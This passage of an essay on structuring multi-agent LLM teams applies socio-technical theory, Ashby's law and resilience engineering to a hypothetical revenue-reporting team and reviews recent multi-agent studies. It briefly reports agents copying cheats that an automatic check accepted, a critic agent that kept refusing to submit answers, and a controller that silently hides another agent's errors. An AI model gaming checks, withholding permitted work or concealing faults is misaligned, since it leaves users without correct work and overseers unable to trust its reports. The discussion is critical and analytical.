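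Most of the time lost on the conventional face went to work that one group had created for another. The cutters were paid by the yard, so they didn't mind leaving some coal for the fillers to dig out. The fillers were paid by the ton, so they gave little thought to how their roof props would affect the pullers. Nobody objected to the extra work, because the mine paid for it. A group that finished early couldn't start the next task because it belonged to another group, whereas the composite team carried on with whatever came next.

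The composite team's output was 51% higher, but its coal was thicker. Relative to what the researchers estimated each face could produce, its output was about 22% higher. The study compared only one face of each kind, and Trist and colleagues claim to have established the direction of the effect but not its size. Trist's 1981 summary overstates the faces' similarity by describing them as alike in every respect except the organisation of work.

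The bigger problem in isolating the effect of roles is that the composite team was also paid differently, with a shared bonus for completing the cycle, and its members had chosen each other. Either the pay or the self-selection could explain much of the difference between the teams.

A second comparison, of two composite faces in the same pit with the same equipment and pay agreement, avoids most of this problem. Men on one face mostly kept to one main task, while men on the other moved freely between tasks. The team that moved between tasks extracted 2 to 3 percentage points more of the available coal and had an absence rate of 8%, compared with 10%. When the work became much heavier, one-day absences doubled on the face with more fixed roles and hardly changed on the other.

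These differences are much smaller than those in the first comparison, so rotation itself probably explains only a small part of the composite team's success. Both later teams shared their pay and let men continue with the next job when they finished their own, which may have mattered more.

The more flexible team also fixed some roles when it needed to. In the hardest period, it gave the most critical jobs only to its most experienced men.

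### What the theory recommends for the revenue team

The central idea is joint optimisation, or designing the technical side of work (tools and processes) and the social side (people, roles and pay) together. Trist reports the claim that improving either side alone leaves the whole working less well than it could. In the revenue team, a faster database or a stronger executor won't help while only the planner sees the user's words. Asking the user to approve every step would catch the mistake but waste their time. Joint optimisation would mean treating which agent can ask questions, what it can see and how often it may interrupt as a single design decision.

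In 1976, Albert Cherns, an associate of the Tavistock Institute, turned the theory into a list of design principles. One of them, minimal critical specification, is summarised in Mumford's *Socio-Technical Design* as the rule that designers must specify what is essential but should specify no more than that. People often take this to mean giving a group clear objectives and letting it decide how to meet them.

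The revenue team's designer did nearly the opposite. The designer specified who writes the plan and who runs the query, which the agents could probably have sorted out themselves, but not who decides what an unclear request means. A design that followed Cherns would name the person who can confirm the meaning of "quarterly" and the agent that may send the email. It would also let the executor look at the database before the planner has finished.

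Cherns also recommended controlling variances, or departures from what should happen, as close as possible to where they begin. The group that runs into a problem should solve it, and information should go first to the people who can act on it. Trist describes a practical method in which a design team lists the most important variances and works out who controls each one. A short version for the revenue team might look like this:

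| Problem | Who first has the evidence | Who can fix it now | Suggested change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelled column name | Executor | Executor | None |
| Wrong type of quarter | Executor, if it also sees the request | Nobody, once the planner has finished | Show the executor the request and let it question the user |
| Refunds that arrive after the query | Executor, if it checks again | Nobody | Let the executor rerun the query before delivery |

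The executor would need information as well as authority. Mumford distinguishes semi-autonomous groups, which may make decisions but can lack the means to make them well, from self-managing groups, which have both the authority and the knowledge. An executor that could change the months but couldn't see the request would still have to guess.

Fred Emery, another Tavistock researcher, described two ways to build spare capacity into an organisation. With redundancy of parts, each worker has a simple job and is easy to replace. With redundancy of functions, each worker can do several jobs, so the group can rearrange itself when conditions change. A second executor that waits in case the first one crashes is a redundant part, and it would not correct the wrong quarters. An executor that can also revise the plan has a redundant function and might correct them.

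According to Trist, supervisors should manage a group's dealings with the outside world and let the group run its own work, as happened on the composite face. Supervisors on the conventional face had to negotiate a price list of 170 items, while the composite face's list had seven. This left supervisors on the composite face more time for safety and planning, although some felt at first that they no longer had a job. A controller that followed this advice would get the revenue team its answers, permissions and budget, but would not choose every next speaker the way Magentic-One's Orchestrator does.

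### Ashby's law of requisite variety

How many different responses does a team need? The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby gave a lower limit in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). The Cybernetics Society quotes his short version, "only variety can destroy variety". Variety here is the number of different states that something can be in. Put more exactly, the law is

different outcomes ≥ different disturbances / different responses

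It holds when any one response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance.

Suppose users may want the first quarter to start in January, February, April or July. These four possibilities are the disturbances, the table the team builds is the response, and the outcome is how far the table's first quarter is from the one the user wanted. The team below knows what the user wants and delivers the closest table it can.

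| Tables the team can build | User wants January | February | April | July | Different outcomes | Minimum by the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January only | Correct | 1 month early | 3 months early | 6 months early | 4 | 4 |
| January or February | Correct | Correct | 2 months early | 5 months early | 3 | 2 |
| All four | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct | 1 | 1 |

The team needs at least four responses to satisfy every user, but having them is not enough. The revenue team's executor can build all four tables, but the planner always writes "January", so the team performs as badly as the one in the first row. Adding a fiscal-year specialist would not help unless somebody found out what the user wanted.

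A designer can also reduce the number of disturbances. If the request form requires users to choose a starting month, the agents don't have to interpret which month they meant. This is a fixed rule, and for a monthly report it may well be better than flexibility.

One response can sometimes deal with many problems, so the law doesn't always require a separate response for each. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its random movements, but still finds food and avoids many kinds of poison. The law's condition doesn't hold here, because the same movement can end many different dangers in the same way. Similarly, one agent that can ask the user a clear question may deal with unclear quarters, refunds and recipients without a specialist for each.

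### Motivation, pay and group ties

Evidence from miners is a reason to test these ideas on agents, but it doesn't show that they work there. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* that designers can learn from human organisations but must allow for how language models differ from people. They would call a principle constructive only if average performance on a set of tasks is higher with it than with a baseline principle. This standard is sensible, but they support their own case with parallels between companies and agent systems and report no experiment that applies it.

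The most obvious difference is that agents don't work for wages. The composite team's members shared a bonus, worth up to 42% of their earnings, that rewarded them for helping later shifts. Agents also don't miss work because of bad roof conditions, so the fall in absence, one of the mines' most striking results, has no real equivalent.

One experiment gives some idea of what happens when a designer copies human accountability. Chen, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, built a system in which roles, coordination and accountability can change while the procedure for combining the agents' work stays the same. They then moved the label "accountable" from one agent to another and repeated the comparison three times.

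Labeling an agent accountable made a difference only when the procedure sent the final product through that agent, and then only because a different model ended up doing the work. The best agent to make accountable varied by model family. The experiment did not find that accountability made agents more careful, which is the effect a manager might hope it has on people. The samples were small, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

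Chen and colleagues also compared the best single model for each benchmark with several ways of combining agents' work. No combination clearly beat the single model. The closest scored 0.54 compared with 0.53 on questions that require several facts, but each team answered only ten questions. These results give little reason to expect that copying a human organisation chart will by itself improve a team.

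Agents can develop something like the cutters' narrow view of their job even without pay. In the Argonne experiment, an agent assigned to criticise kept refusing to submit answers, which deprived the whole team of feedback. Its instructions seem to have had an effect similar to the cutters' piece rate, since they covered only its own task. A designer could put the user's goal in every role prompt and tell agents to consider who uses their work next. This would take little effort, but none of these studies tested it separately.

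Ties between workers are harder to replace. Conventional miners trusted the men in their own group and were suspicious of the other 13 groups. On the composite face, everyone belonged to the same group, and men thought about how their work would affect later shifts. Agents have no old friendships or rivalries to overcome, but they also have no personal ties that would prompt them to warn a colleague, so they need a channel for warnings and an instruction to use it.

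### Changing jobs is cheap, but something gets lost

Miners needed training and experience before they could do several jobs safely. Agents that run on the same model can often change jobs with a new prompt and different tools. This removes one of the main arguments for narrow roles in human teams, the expense of training everyone to do every job.

The Argonne experiment comes closest to testing redundancy of functions in agents. Removing the reviewer's gate helped about as much as removing all the roles, so versatility seems to have mattered less than who had the right to make one decision. This result fits better with Cherns's advice to be careful about what a role fixes than with Emery's advice to give everyone several jobs.

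Rotation also taught miners what each shift could do. Men who had worked all three shifts accepted that a later shift might have to finish some of their work. An agent that changes roles doesn't automatically gain this kind of understanding. If it starts with an empty context window, it may know less about the task than the agent it replaces. If it keeps everything it has read, old instructions may interfere with its new job.

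Some of the human evidence favours fixed roles. Mumford reports that in Swedish experiments with group work, self-managing groups whose members were separated in space or time had more trouble coordinating than groups under ordinary bureaucratic control. They needed excellent information systems to make up for it. Agents with separate context windows are in a rather similar position, so a flexible agent team may depend more on good shared records than the miners did, who could see the state of the coal face for themselves.

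### Several copies may not be a real reserve

Emery's argument for versatile workers assumes that when one of them fails, another can take over and do better. For agents, that depends on why the first one failed. A fresh copy can finish the query if the executor crashes or fills its context window. But if the executor misreads "quarterly", a fresh copy of the same model will probably misread it too, for the same reason that agents' votes often contain correlated errors. In that case, a second agent helps only if it has information, a test or access to the user that the first one lacked.

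This also changes how Ashby's law applies. If ten copies with ten different job titles all respond to an unclear request by building a table that starts in January, the team has only one response, even though it looks varied.

### People are still part of the system

An agent team's social side includes the user who writes the request, the employee who knows how the company defines its quarters and the manager who is responsible for the table. Joint optimisation applies to these people because they do have limited time and motives of their own. A control loop that generates good questions will still fail if nobody has time to answer them.

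In *From Replacement to Orchestration*, Boussaid, Heemskerk and colleagues (2026) apply the theory to researchers who work with agents in large companies. They warn that adding agents to an unchanged organisation can create more coordination work. One proposal is an "autonomy wallet", which limits each agent's computing time, spending, data access and decision-making authority. When an agent reaches a limit, a person has to step in. This is quite close to minimal critical specification, since it sets boundaries but leaves open how the work is done within them.

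The proposal is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. Boussaid and colleagues base the design on scenarios for 2040, comparisons with existing practice and interviews with four people, three of whom are co-authors. They did not measure whether a company that used the design did better than one that didn't.

The history of human work teams gives some reason for caution. According to Mumford, many companies tried socio-technical methods in the 1970s, but few attempts had much long-term success. Trist mentions one very large organisation that had set up 90 work teams over ten years, only two of which still existed at the end. Layoffs broke up some teams, and others faded after the person who had started them left, however well they had done financially.

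The same could happen to an adaptive agent team. Suppose one person in the finance department answers the controller's questions about quarters, then changes jobs. If nobody takes over and the company never wrote the convention down, the questions will go unanswered and the planner will have to guess again.

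## What resilience engineering says about adapting under surprise

Resilience engineering studies how systems keep working when events fall outside their plans. For example, a controller that sends every question about quarters to one person in finance has no plan for when that person leaves. David Woods, Erik Hollnagel and others founded the field in the 2000s, drawing on work in hospitals, aviation and space flight.

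Every system adapts to some extent, so Woods, in *Essential Characteristics of Resilience* (2006), reserves the word "resilience" for handling disruptions that a system's built-in ways of adapting don't cover. This is a demanding standard for a control loop, because pausing, clarifying, arbitrating and replanning are all built in. A controller that asks which quarter an ambiguous request refers to is only doing what its designer planned. It would show resilience by handling a disruption that the four interventions couldn't resolve.

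### Robustness and graceful extensibility

A robust system copes with a wide range of disruptions that its designers foresaw. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, Woods (2016) defines graceful extensibility as a system's ability to stretch when a surprise pushes it past what it can normally handle. The opposite is brittleness, a sudden collapse in performance at that limit.

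Suppose the retailer moves the start of its fiscal year from February to January. The last quarter of the old year then has only two months, November and December. Asking users to choose between fiscal and calendar quarters makes the revenue team more robust, but it doesn't cover this case. A brittle team would fill in four rows as usual and give no warning. A team with graceful extensibility might notice the short quarter, ask an accountant how to report it, deliver the other three rows and hold back the fourth.

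The team can do this only if it already has a way to reach an accountant. Woods (2018) stresses that the capacity to stretch must exist before the surprise. Woods also counts sticking to a plan as adaptation, as long as the system keeps checking whether the plan still fits. A controller that looks at the short quarter and decides to continue could therefore be adapting well.

Woods estimates how close a system is to collapse by comparing its remaining capacity to respond with current demands and those expected soon. A system that has used up this capacity is saturated. The evidence for the theory comes mainly from case studies, which are useful for showing how people stretch a system but not for predicting how much a particular design change would help.

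### Hollnagel's four abilities

Hollnagel (2010) defines resilience as a system's ability to adjust before, during or after a disturbance so that it can keep operating. *RAG*, a chapter on the Resilience Analysis Grid method, divides this ability into the abilities to respond, monitor, learn and anticipate. It recommends assessing these directly, because accident counts measure outcomes and not what the system can do.

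| Ability | What the control loop supplies | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Respond | All four interventions | Responses that nobody built in |
| Monitor | The observing step, and answers to clarifying questions | Signals from outside the team |
| Learn | Records that replanning can use | A correct explanation of past failures |
| Anticipate | Estimates of rework, and pauses before irreversible steps | Long-term changes in demands and resources |

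The four interventions mostly provide the first ability. The loop starts with monitoring, but it usually collects signals about the team, such as repeated steps and tokens used. Hollnagel (2022) also includes monitoring what happens outside the organisation, which for the revenue team would mean following changes to the company's accounting rules.

Learning is the weakest of the four. A controller can save every message and still learn the wrong lesson, as happened when agents copied cheats that an automatic check had accepted. The supervisor that redesigned teams of chip programmers came closer to learning in Hollnagel's sense, because it looked for the reason several teams had failed in the same way.

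### Three ways to fail at adapting

In *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail* (2011), Woods and Branlat describe three traps, with examples from urban firefighting and crisis management.

A system can run out of capacity to respond as problems pile up, which resilience engineering calls decompensation. Suppose a database upgrade renames hundreds of columns overnight. The agents send the user 10 questions an hour, and the user can answer 6. After five hours, 20 questions are waiting, and a new one will take more than three hours to reach the front. Each waiting question may also keep an agent paused. A controller that assigns every question a fixed penalty of 4 actions would not account for this backlog, because each extra question delays all those behind it. Woods's remedy is to anticipate the overload. The controller could track how much time the user has left, and group questions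 or postpone work on minor tables before a queue forms.

Agents can also work at cross purposes, each adapting sensibly to its own job but making the team as a whole do worse. Woods cites hospital units that protect their own capacity at the expense of others. In an agent team, suppose the designer tells the executor to be quick and the reviewer to catch every error. The executor starts reusing last month's saved totals. The reviewer finds that some are out of date and reruns every query, which slows the database, so the executor relies on saved totals even more. Someone has to coordinate the two roles, and neither agent has that job.

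The last trap is holding on to behaviour that used to work. Suppose the user once confirmed that the first quarter starts in February, and the next 24 monthly tables were correct. A simple estimate from this record puts the chance of an error next month at 1 in 26, or about 0.04. A question is worth asking only above a threshold of 0.13, so the controller stops asking. Then the company changes its fiscal year. The estimate was reasonable while conditions stayed the same, but it doesn't account for evidence that they have changed, such as an announcement from the finance department. Woods recommends revising the model when such evidence arrives, before a failure forces the change.

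### Mann Gulch: when roles fell apart

A famous disaster is a reason to be careful about treating these traps as an argument for loose roles, which agents can change as soon as conditions change.

In August 1949, 15 smokejumpers (firefighters who arrive by parachute) landed near a fire in Mann Gulch, Montana, where a ranger joined them. Thirteen of the 16 men died. *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations* (Weick, 1993) argues that the loss of the crew's role structure was a major cause.

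The crew expected a routine fire that they could surround by ten the next morning. The foreman, Wagner Dodge, normally led from the front and chose escape routes. The second in command, William Hellman, normally walked at the back, repeated orders and checked that the men understood them. When Dodge went to eat with the ranger, he told Hellman to lead the crew towards the river. Hellman had little practice leading, and nobody took his place at the back. The men spread out, and another crew member tried to take charge.

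Dodge rejoined them and saw that the fire had crossed the gulch 200 yards ahead. He turned the crew uphill and told them to drop their tools. He then lit a second fire in the grass in front of them and ordered them to lie down in its ashes, where the main fire would have little left to burn. No one obeyed. Dodge survived in the ashes, and two men who had stayed together escaped through a gap in the ridge.

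Weick argues that roles and understanding depend on each other. As the roles broke down, the men found it harder to make sense of events, and their confusion weakened the roles further. By the time Dodge lit his fire, the men no longer saw him as a leader giving an order. Weick suggests that people who stop understanding a situation should pay more attention to their roles and their ties to one another, so that these don't collapse along with their understanding.

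This reading is plausible, but it rests on one case, with no comparison to test it. Weick relied on a book by Norman Maclean, who interviewed the two surviving crew members almost 30 years later, after Dodge had died. The men may also have refused simply because lighting a fire looked insane, and they might have run from it even in a well-organised crew.

The part about Hellman's place in the line applies fairly directly to agents. Suppose the controller turns the reviewer into a second executor to meet a deadline. The queries finish sooner, but nobody checks the table. When a controller gives an agent a new role, it also has to reassign the duties of the agent's old role.

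Weick also suggests that each person keep the whole set of roles in mind and take over any that becomes vacant. This would be easy to try with agents by putting every role description in every prompt, although this would take up context window space.

### Incident command: changing roles by rule

Gregory Bigley and Karlene Roberts give a more encouraging account of formal roles in *The Incident Command System* (2001). They studied how one fire department used this system, which many emergency services use to organise people at a scene. It looks like a bureaucracy, with standard positions and a clear chain of command, but they found that its structure could change quickly.

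The first officer to arrive takes command and fills further positions from a standard set as the incident grows. People switch positions as needs change, and the commander closes positions that are no longer useful. The commander hands over command to another officer through a briefing, so that everyone knows who is in charge. Someone with special expertise can make a decision without holding the highest rank. If the approach fails, the commander can pull the crews back and try another. Firefighters may improvise within limits, and officers work to keep a shared picture of the incident.

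At Mann Gulch, Dodge also changed who was leading, but the crew had no procedure for covering the job Hellman left. In the incident command system, fixed positions and fixed rules for handing them over let a crew adapt by changing who fills each position.

Groups can sometimes work out such changes without rules if they have enough time. Weick contrasts the smokejumpers, who had about 10 minutes, with 16 survivors of a plane crash in the Andes, who lived in the mountains for 10 weeks. Two medical students led the survivors while the injured needed care, the captain of their sports team took over when food and water became urgent, and others led later. An agent team that has to work out new roles during an emergency may also run out of time, even though agents exchange messages much faster than people talk.

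For the revenue team, a designer could prepare a "data investigator" role that the controller activates only when the database changes. An agent that gives up a role would report what it knows, what it has assumed and which actions are still running. Exactly one agent at a time would have the right to email the board. This fits minimal critical specification because the designer specifies the handover but doesn't decide in advance which agent does each job.

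The study is limited evidence for this design because it covers a single department and doesn't compare the system with another way of handling the same incidents. Firefighters also practise these handovers, so the rules alone may not explain how well the handovers worked.

### People and language models under disruption

Two recent papers try to measure resilience in artificial agents. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) compared groups of people with groups of GPT-4 agents in a simulated orchard, where players collected apples from six trees. A tree regrew apples faster the more it had left, and it disappeared for good if someone took its last one. A player pursuing its own short-term gain could therefore ruin the orchard for everyone.

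Every group included a bot that harvested without restraint. The researchers also removed apples at random one, two or three times per run, with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of removing each apple on a tree that had more than one. This made nine scenarios. Only some groups could exchange messages.

The resilience score combines four measures: apples left, trees left, how equally players shared the apples, and how long each player waited between apples. The score for one measure is

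score = (t + F · d + R · r) / (t + d + r)

where t is the time before the disruption, d is the length of the decline and r is the length of the recovery. F and R are the average level of the measure during the decline and the recovery, as a share of a baseline. (The paper defines F and R as totals over time, but then a run that matched the baseline wouldn't score 1, so averages are probably what it means.) Suppose a disruption comes at step 100. The number of apples averages 60% of the baseline for 50 steps and then 80% for 100 steps. The score is (100 + 30 + 80) / 250 = 0.84.

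The overall score is the harmonic mean of the four, which gives extra weight to a bad result. Three scores of 1 and one of 0.25 have an ordinary average of 0.81 but a harmonic mean of 0.57.

People consistently scored higher than the GPT-4 agents, and messages changed people's scores only slightly. Without messages, the agents' scores fell sharply as the disruptions grew. Messages helped the agents, but their scores still dropped when disruptions were both frequent and severe. The agents tended to take the last apples, and their orchards collapsed within 250 steps. Only people took a harsher test of 1,000 steps, in which groups with messages scored above 0.79 in every scenario and kept about 60% of the trees.

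The gap may reflect ordinary restraint as much as resilience. All groups had the same baseline, taken from the middle of the four groups' typical results, so a group that always left more apples on the trees got a higher score even if shocks affected it just as much. GPT-4 is also an old model, and it received a text description of the orchard while people saw it on a screen.

The experiment shows that messages helped one kind of agent cope with shocks, but it doesn't test adaptive control, because no controller watched or directed the agents.

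### Resilience measures for household robots

*Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) comes closer. It tested 10 methods of controlling simulated robots on 400 household tasks, such as finding and moving objects. The researchers disturbed the robots' surroundings and reworded their instructions, then measured three things:

- Recovery cost is the extra work needed to get back on track, relative to the work that remained.
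- Instability is how much a robot's behaviour changes after a small change in its instructions or conditions.
- Stress capacity is the highest level of disturbance, from 0 to 1, at which performance stays acceptable.

Methods with similar success rates could differ widely in recovery cost. Reflexion and CoPAL succeeded in 56.3% and 55.8% of tasks, but Reflexion's recovery cost was 57.3 and CoPAL's was 11.9. No method was best on all three measures. CoPAL had the highest stress capacity, at 0.85, while Inner Monologue was the most stable. A low recovery cost didn't always come with a high success rate. ReAct had the lowest recovery cost, at 6.5, but succeeded in only 38.5% of tasks.

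The researchers then added three monitors to a central language-model planner. The first checked for problems such as outdated object locations and repeated tool failures, and added advice to the planner's next prompt. The second kept a record of finished and unfinished subtasks so that the planner wouldn't repeat itself. The third detected stalls, such as two robots both waiting, and prompted the planner to take a useful action or stop.

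| Monitor | Recovery cost, before and after | Completion, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on recovery | 59.1 → 33.7 | 0.887 → 0.819 |
| Record of subtasks | 51.0 → 43.0 | 0.903 → 0.750 |
| Stall detector | 36.7 → 99.6 | 0.833 → 0.917 |

The first two monitors reduced the resources needed for recovery but also reduced completion, while the stall detector increased both. A controller designed only to minimize recovery resources could therefore finish less of the work. The paper gives no margins of error for these comparisons, so the smaller changes may be noise.

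This tests part of a control loop, since the monitors observe, diagnose and intervene, and the researchers also ran the same planner without them. But the monitors could only advise the planner. They couldn't question a user, settle a disagreement or change a role. Rewording an instruction is also different from leaving out information.

The paper also probably does not measure graceful extensibility in Woods's sense. The researchers chose the disturbances and their levels in advance, so the test is closer to one of robustness. They built the stall detector after seeing planners stall, so it handles a failure that was no longer a surprise.

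### How far the human lessons apply to a controller

Experience helps human responders notice dangers that no one told them to look for. Dodge apparently invented his escape fire on the spot. Most of his experience was in forests, where the tactic wouldn't have worked, but he knew that a fire needs fuel and that it is better to choose where to meet it. Firefighters later learned the tactic as standard knowledge, so it became a planned response.

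A language model has been trained on accounts of far more emergencies than Dodge ever saw, but it often lacks information about what is normal in a particular workplace. An accountant who has closed the books for ten years would notice at once that a two-month quarter is odd, while a model acting as controller might need a record of past quarters to detect anything unusual.

People also have a stake in the outcome. Dodge's life depended on his idea, and an accountant may lose a job over an error in a table. An agent has no such reason to keep looking for problems once it has followed its instructions. But a controller doesn't panic, and fear probably helped to scatter the crew at Mann Gulch.

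Unlike fixed rules, a controller that runs on a language model can flag something odd that no programmer anticipated, but only if it shows up in the inputs the designer provides. For example, the controller can't detect that the fiscal year has changed if nobody connects it to announcements from finance.

Woods (2025), in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, recalls Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning about literal-minded machines, which act correctly according to their model of the world but can't detect when the actual world differs from it. The revenue planner makes this mistake when it builds a correct plan for the wrong quarters, and a controller with the same model of the world would approve the plan.

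Woods also draws on a re-analysis of 18 aviation incidents and accidents by Rayo and colleagues, which found that when one automated system compensates for another's faults, it can hide them and leave the crew with a situation that is harder to recover from. Suppose the controller silently changes "January" to "February" in the planner's work every month. The tables are correct, so nobody fixes the planner. When the controller fails one month, the error returns, and the user doesn't know it was ever there. A study of incidents can't show how often such corrections prevent trouble, but the controller should at least log each one where a person will see it.

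Designers can look for missing signals by causing small failures on purpose. According to Woods, some organisations that run critical digital services welcome small failures as a chance to learn, and review them without blaming anyone. A designer could rename a database column, or ask the user not to reply for a day, and watch what the agent team does. Such a drill covers only failures the designer can imagine, but it may still reveal that an agent detected the problem and had no way to report it.

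## Fixed and adaptive teams compared, and what should stay fixed

Drills can show where one team fails, but choosing between a fixed team and an adaptive one requires comparing them, and a careless comparison can easily lead readers to attribute a difference in results to the wrong cause.

### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose a designer adds a controller to the revenue team, lets it question the user, and finds that the team now builds the right table more often. The controller itself may account for little of the improvement, because the new team also makes more model calls and can reach the user. The old team might have done just as well with one more line in the planner's prompt, such as "ask which quarters the user means".

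Both teams therefore need the same budget and the same information, including the same access to the user. In the Argonne study, Yang and colleagues count a part of a team as useful only if removing it makes results worse under these conditions. The budget needs a careful definition. In a pilot for *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, a study of customer service, Yang and Shi (2026) found that a single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. Each agent in a team reads its own copy of the instructions, so a limit on all tokens would mostly penalise the team for duplicated prompts. Yang and Shi limited only the tokens that agents wrote.

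The comparison also needs a single agent, because even the best team may not be worth its cost. Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, compared automatically generated teams with one model that answers several times and keeps its most common answer. The generated teams consistently did worse and cost up to ten times as much. On one dataset, teams designed by experts scored higher and cost less than the generated ones. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that a single agent matched or beat five team designs when all had the same thinking budget, except when the single agent could no longer make good use of the text in its context.

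Finally, some of the tasks must be ambiguous. Each ambiguous task should also have a fully specified version, so that the test can measure the harm done by needless questions. None of the experiments below meets all these conditions.

### Agents that choose their own roles

Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, reports more than 20,000 runs with teams of 4 to 256 agents. Three of the designs matter most here:

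- In the ordered team, agents work one after another. Each reads the finished work of those before it, then picks a role or sits the task out.
- In the coordinator team, one agent reads the task and gives every other agent a role. Those agents then work in parallel.
- In the autonomous team, all agents choose at once. They know which roles agents took on earlier tasks but not what the others are choosing now.

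| Test | Ordered | Coordinator | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 8 agents, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.724 | 0.640 | 0.503 |
| 16 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.875 | 0.767 | Not reported |
| 16 agents, DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.829 | 0.738 | Not reported |
| 16 agents, GLM-5 | 0.800 | 0.713 | Not reported |

Another language model graded the work, giving one to four points each for accuracy, completeness, coherence and practical usefulness. The score is the total divided by 16, so 0.875 means 14 points and 0.767 means about 12.3.

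No team in the table had fixed roles, although the title suggests that these results show fixed roles doing worse. Even the coordinator assigned new roles for each task. The teams differed in who chose the roles and what the agents could see. The ordered agents saw finished work, while the coordinator's agents worked without seeing each other's. That alone could explain the gap. The autonomous agents had the least information and often duplicated each other's roles.

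The teams probably used different numbers of tokens too. Dochkina's efficiency figures for DeepSeek imply about 28,000 tokens per task for the coordinator team and 47,000 for the ordered one. Dochkina also acknowledges that model graders may prefer longer answers, which could favour a team whose agents keep adding to each other's work. The paper reports no single-agent baseline.

The 16-agent tests in the table also left out the hardest tasks, the only ones the paper describes as having incomplete information. On those tasks, the ordered team's score fell to 0.594 with Claude and 0.629 with DeepSeek, and there is no separate coordinator score to compare.

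A smaller test with eight agents compared free and fixed roles directly. Claude scored 0.594 with free roles and 0.574 with fixed ones, while GLM-5 scored 0.519 with free roles and 0.574 with fixed ones. On the 16-point scale, Claude scored 0.3 points higher with free roles and GLM-5 scored 0.9 points lower. The paper gives no margins of error, and these results are very weak support for its advice that assigning roles in advance is an "anti-pattern".

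Dochkina attributes the difference to a threshold of ability, below which agents can't judge when they have nothing to add. Claude's agents chose to sit out 8.6% of the time and GLM-5's only 0.8%. This explanation is reasonable, but results from two models aren't enough to establish a threshold. GLM-5 also chose its own roles in the ordered team and did better there than under a coordinator, so what an agent can see before choosing may matter as much as how capable it is.

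Dochkina also ran shock tests on teams of 32 agents, removing a random agent, removing the best-connected agent, or giving a quarter of the agents a different model. Quality recovered within one iteration each time. None of these shocks involved an unclear request. The teams used preset communication structures, not the ordered procedure, so the tests don't show that self-chosen roles make a team resilient. The table of designs includes a resilience score, 0.829 for the ordered team and 0.774 for the coordinator team, but the paper doesn't describe the test behind these scores.

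### When more agents help

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, asked when a team beats a single agent at all. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models and six sets of tasks. The current version of the paper has 260 combinations of model, design and task set, up from 180 in an earlier version that Kim and Liu (2026) summarised for Google Research in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*.

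| Tasks | Single agent's average score | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 0.349 | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 0.318 | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 0.629 | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 0.344 | +2% | −19% |
| Software repair | 0.522 | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 0.568 | −39% | −70% |

Averaged over all the results, the teams did 0.3% worse than the single agent. The financial tasks split naturally, so one agent could read regulatory news while others searched company filings and studied operations. In Minecraft, where the tasks didn't split naturally, a single agent could craft a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone and crafting. The team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although every agent could already see the inventory, and used its budget on messages.

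Kim and colleagues also derived a rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. In their fitted equation, adding agents has a small positive effect (0.040) and a negative effect that grows with the single agent's score (−0.236 per standard deviation). The two cancel when that score is 0.040 / 0.236 = 0.17 standard deviations above average, which is about 45%. The 0.040 estimate is too small to distinguish from zero, so the threshold is less exact than this calculation suggests. The rule still predicted whether the best team would help in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set. The published version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), describes it as a practical selection rule and not a universal principle.

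The study also reports that agents working independently amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under a coordinator. These figures need more caution because they use the tokens in the logs to estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause. The rate of failed tasks rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3.

### Does the 45% rule hold with users?

Yang and Shi tested the rule on about 7,950 simulated conversations in which a customer supplied information bit by bit. These conversations were closer to ambiguous requests than anything in the original study. In the team, one agent planned and talked to the customer, another used the database, and a third advised on company policy. The team could write up to four times as many tokens as a single agent had needed for a fairly long conversation.

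The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of 13 combinations of model and subject and tied in the other. In the main analysis, its success rate was 28 percentage points lower on average. The rule predicted that the team would do better in two of these combinations, where the single agent succeeded about a third of the time, but the team's success rate was 13 and 22 points lower. Teams often ran out of budget, but without the limit they at best matched the single agent, while writing 5.5 times as much.

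The team was at a serious disadvantage, though, because its planner never saw descriptions of the database tools and the database agent carried out only 25% of the planner's orders exactly as written. Yang and Shi found a partial fix but did not repeat the main experiment with it. The result therefore applies more to teams whose planner can't see the tools, like the revenue planner, than to teams whose planner can. Changing the simulated customer also turned the one tie into a 10-point gain for the team.

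In *TeamBench*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a pattern that fits the rule better. Their planner could read the full requirements but not edit files, their executor could edit files but not read the full requirements, and their verifier gave the final verdict. On the 20% of tasks where a single agent did worst, the team scored 15.7 points higher than the single agent. On the 60% where the single agent did best, the team scored 7 to 10 points lower.

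Some of that pattern is probably due to chance, because a single agent's lowest scores include some bad luck, and a second attempt by any agent would tend to improve them. Yang and Shi avoided this problem by measuring each model's ability on other subjects. They could not tell whether the benefit of a team shrinks as ability rises, because their margin of error was wide enough to include both a steep decline and no decline.

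These experiments give good reasons to try a single agent first, but none tests whether a team should change its roles when a request turns out to be unclear.

### The case for fixed structure

The strongest reasons for keeping some things fixed have less to do with scores than with limiting damage and knowing who is responsible.

Many companies don't let the employee who enters a payment also release it. This separation of duties means that one mistaken or dishonest person can't complete a harmful action alone. In the revenue team, it would stop the agent that builds the table from also approving the email to the board.

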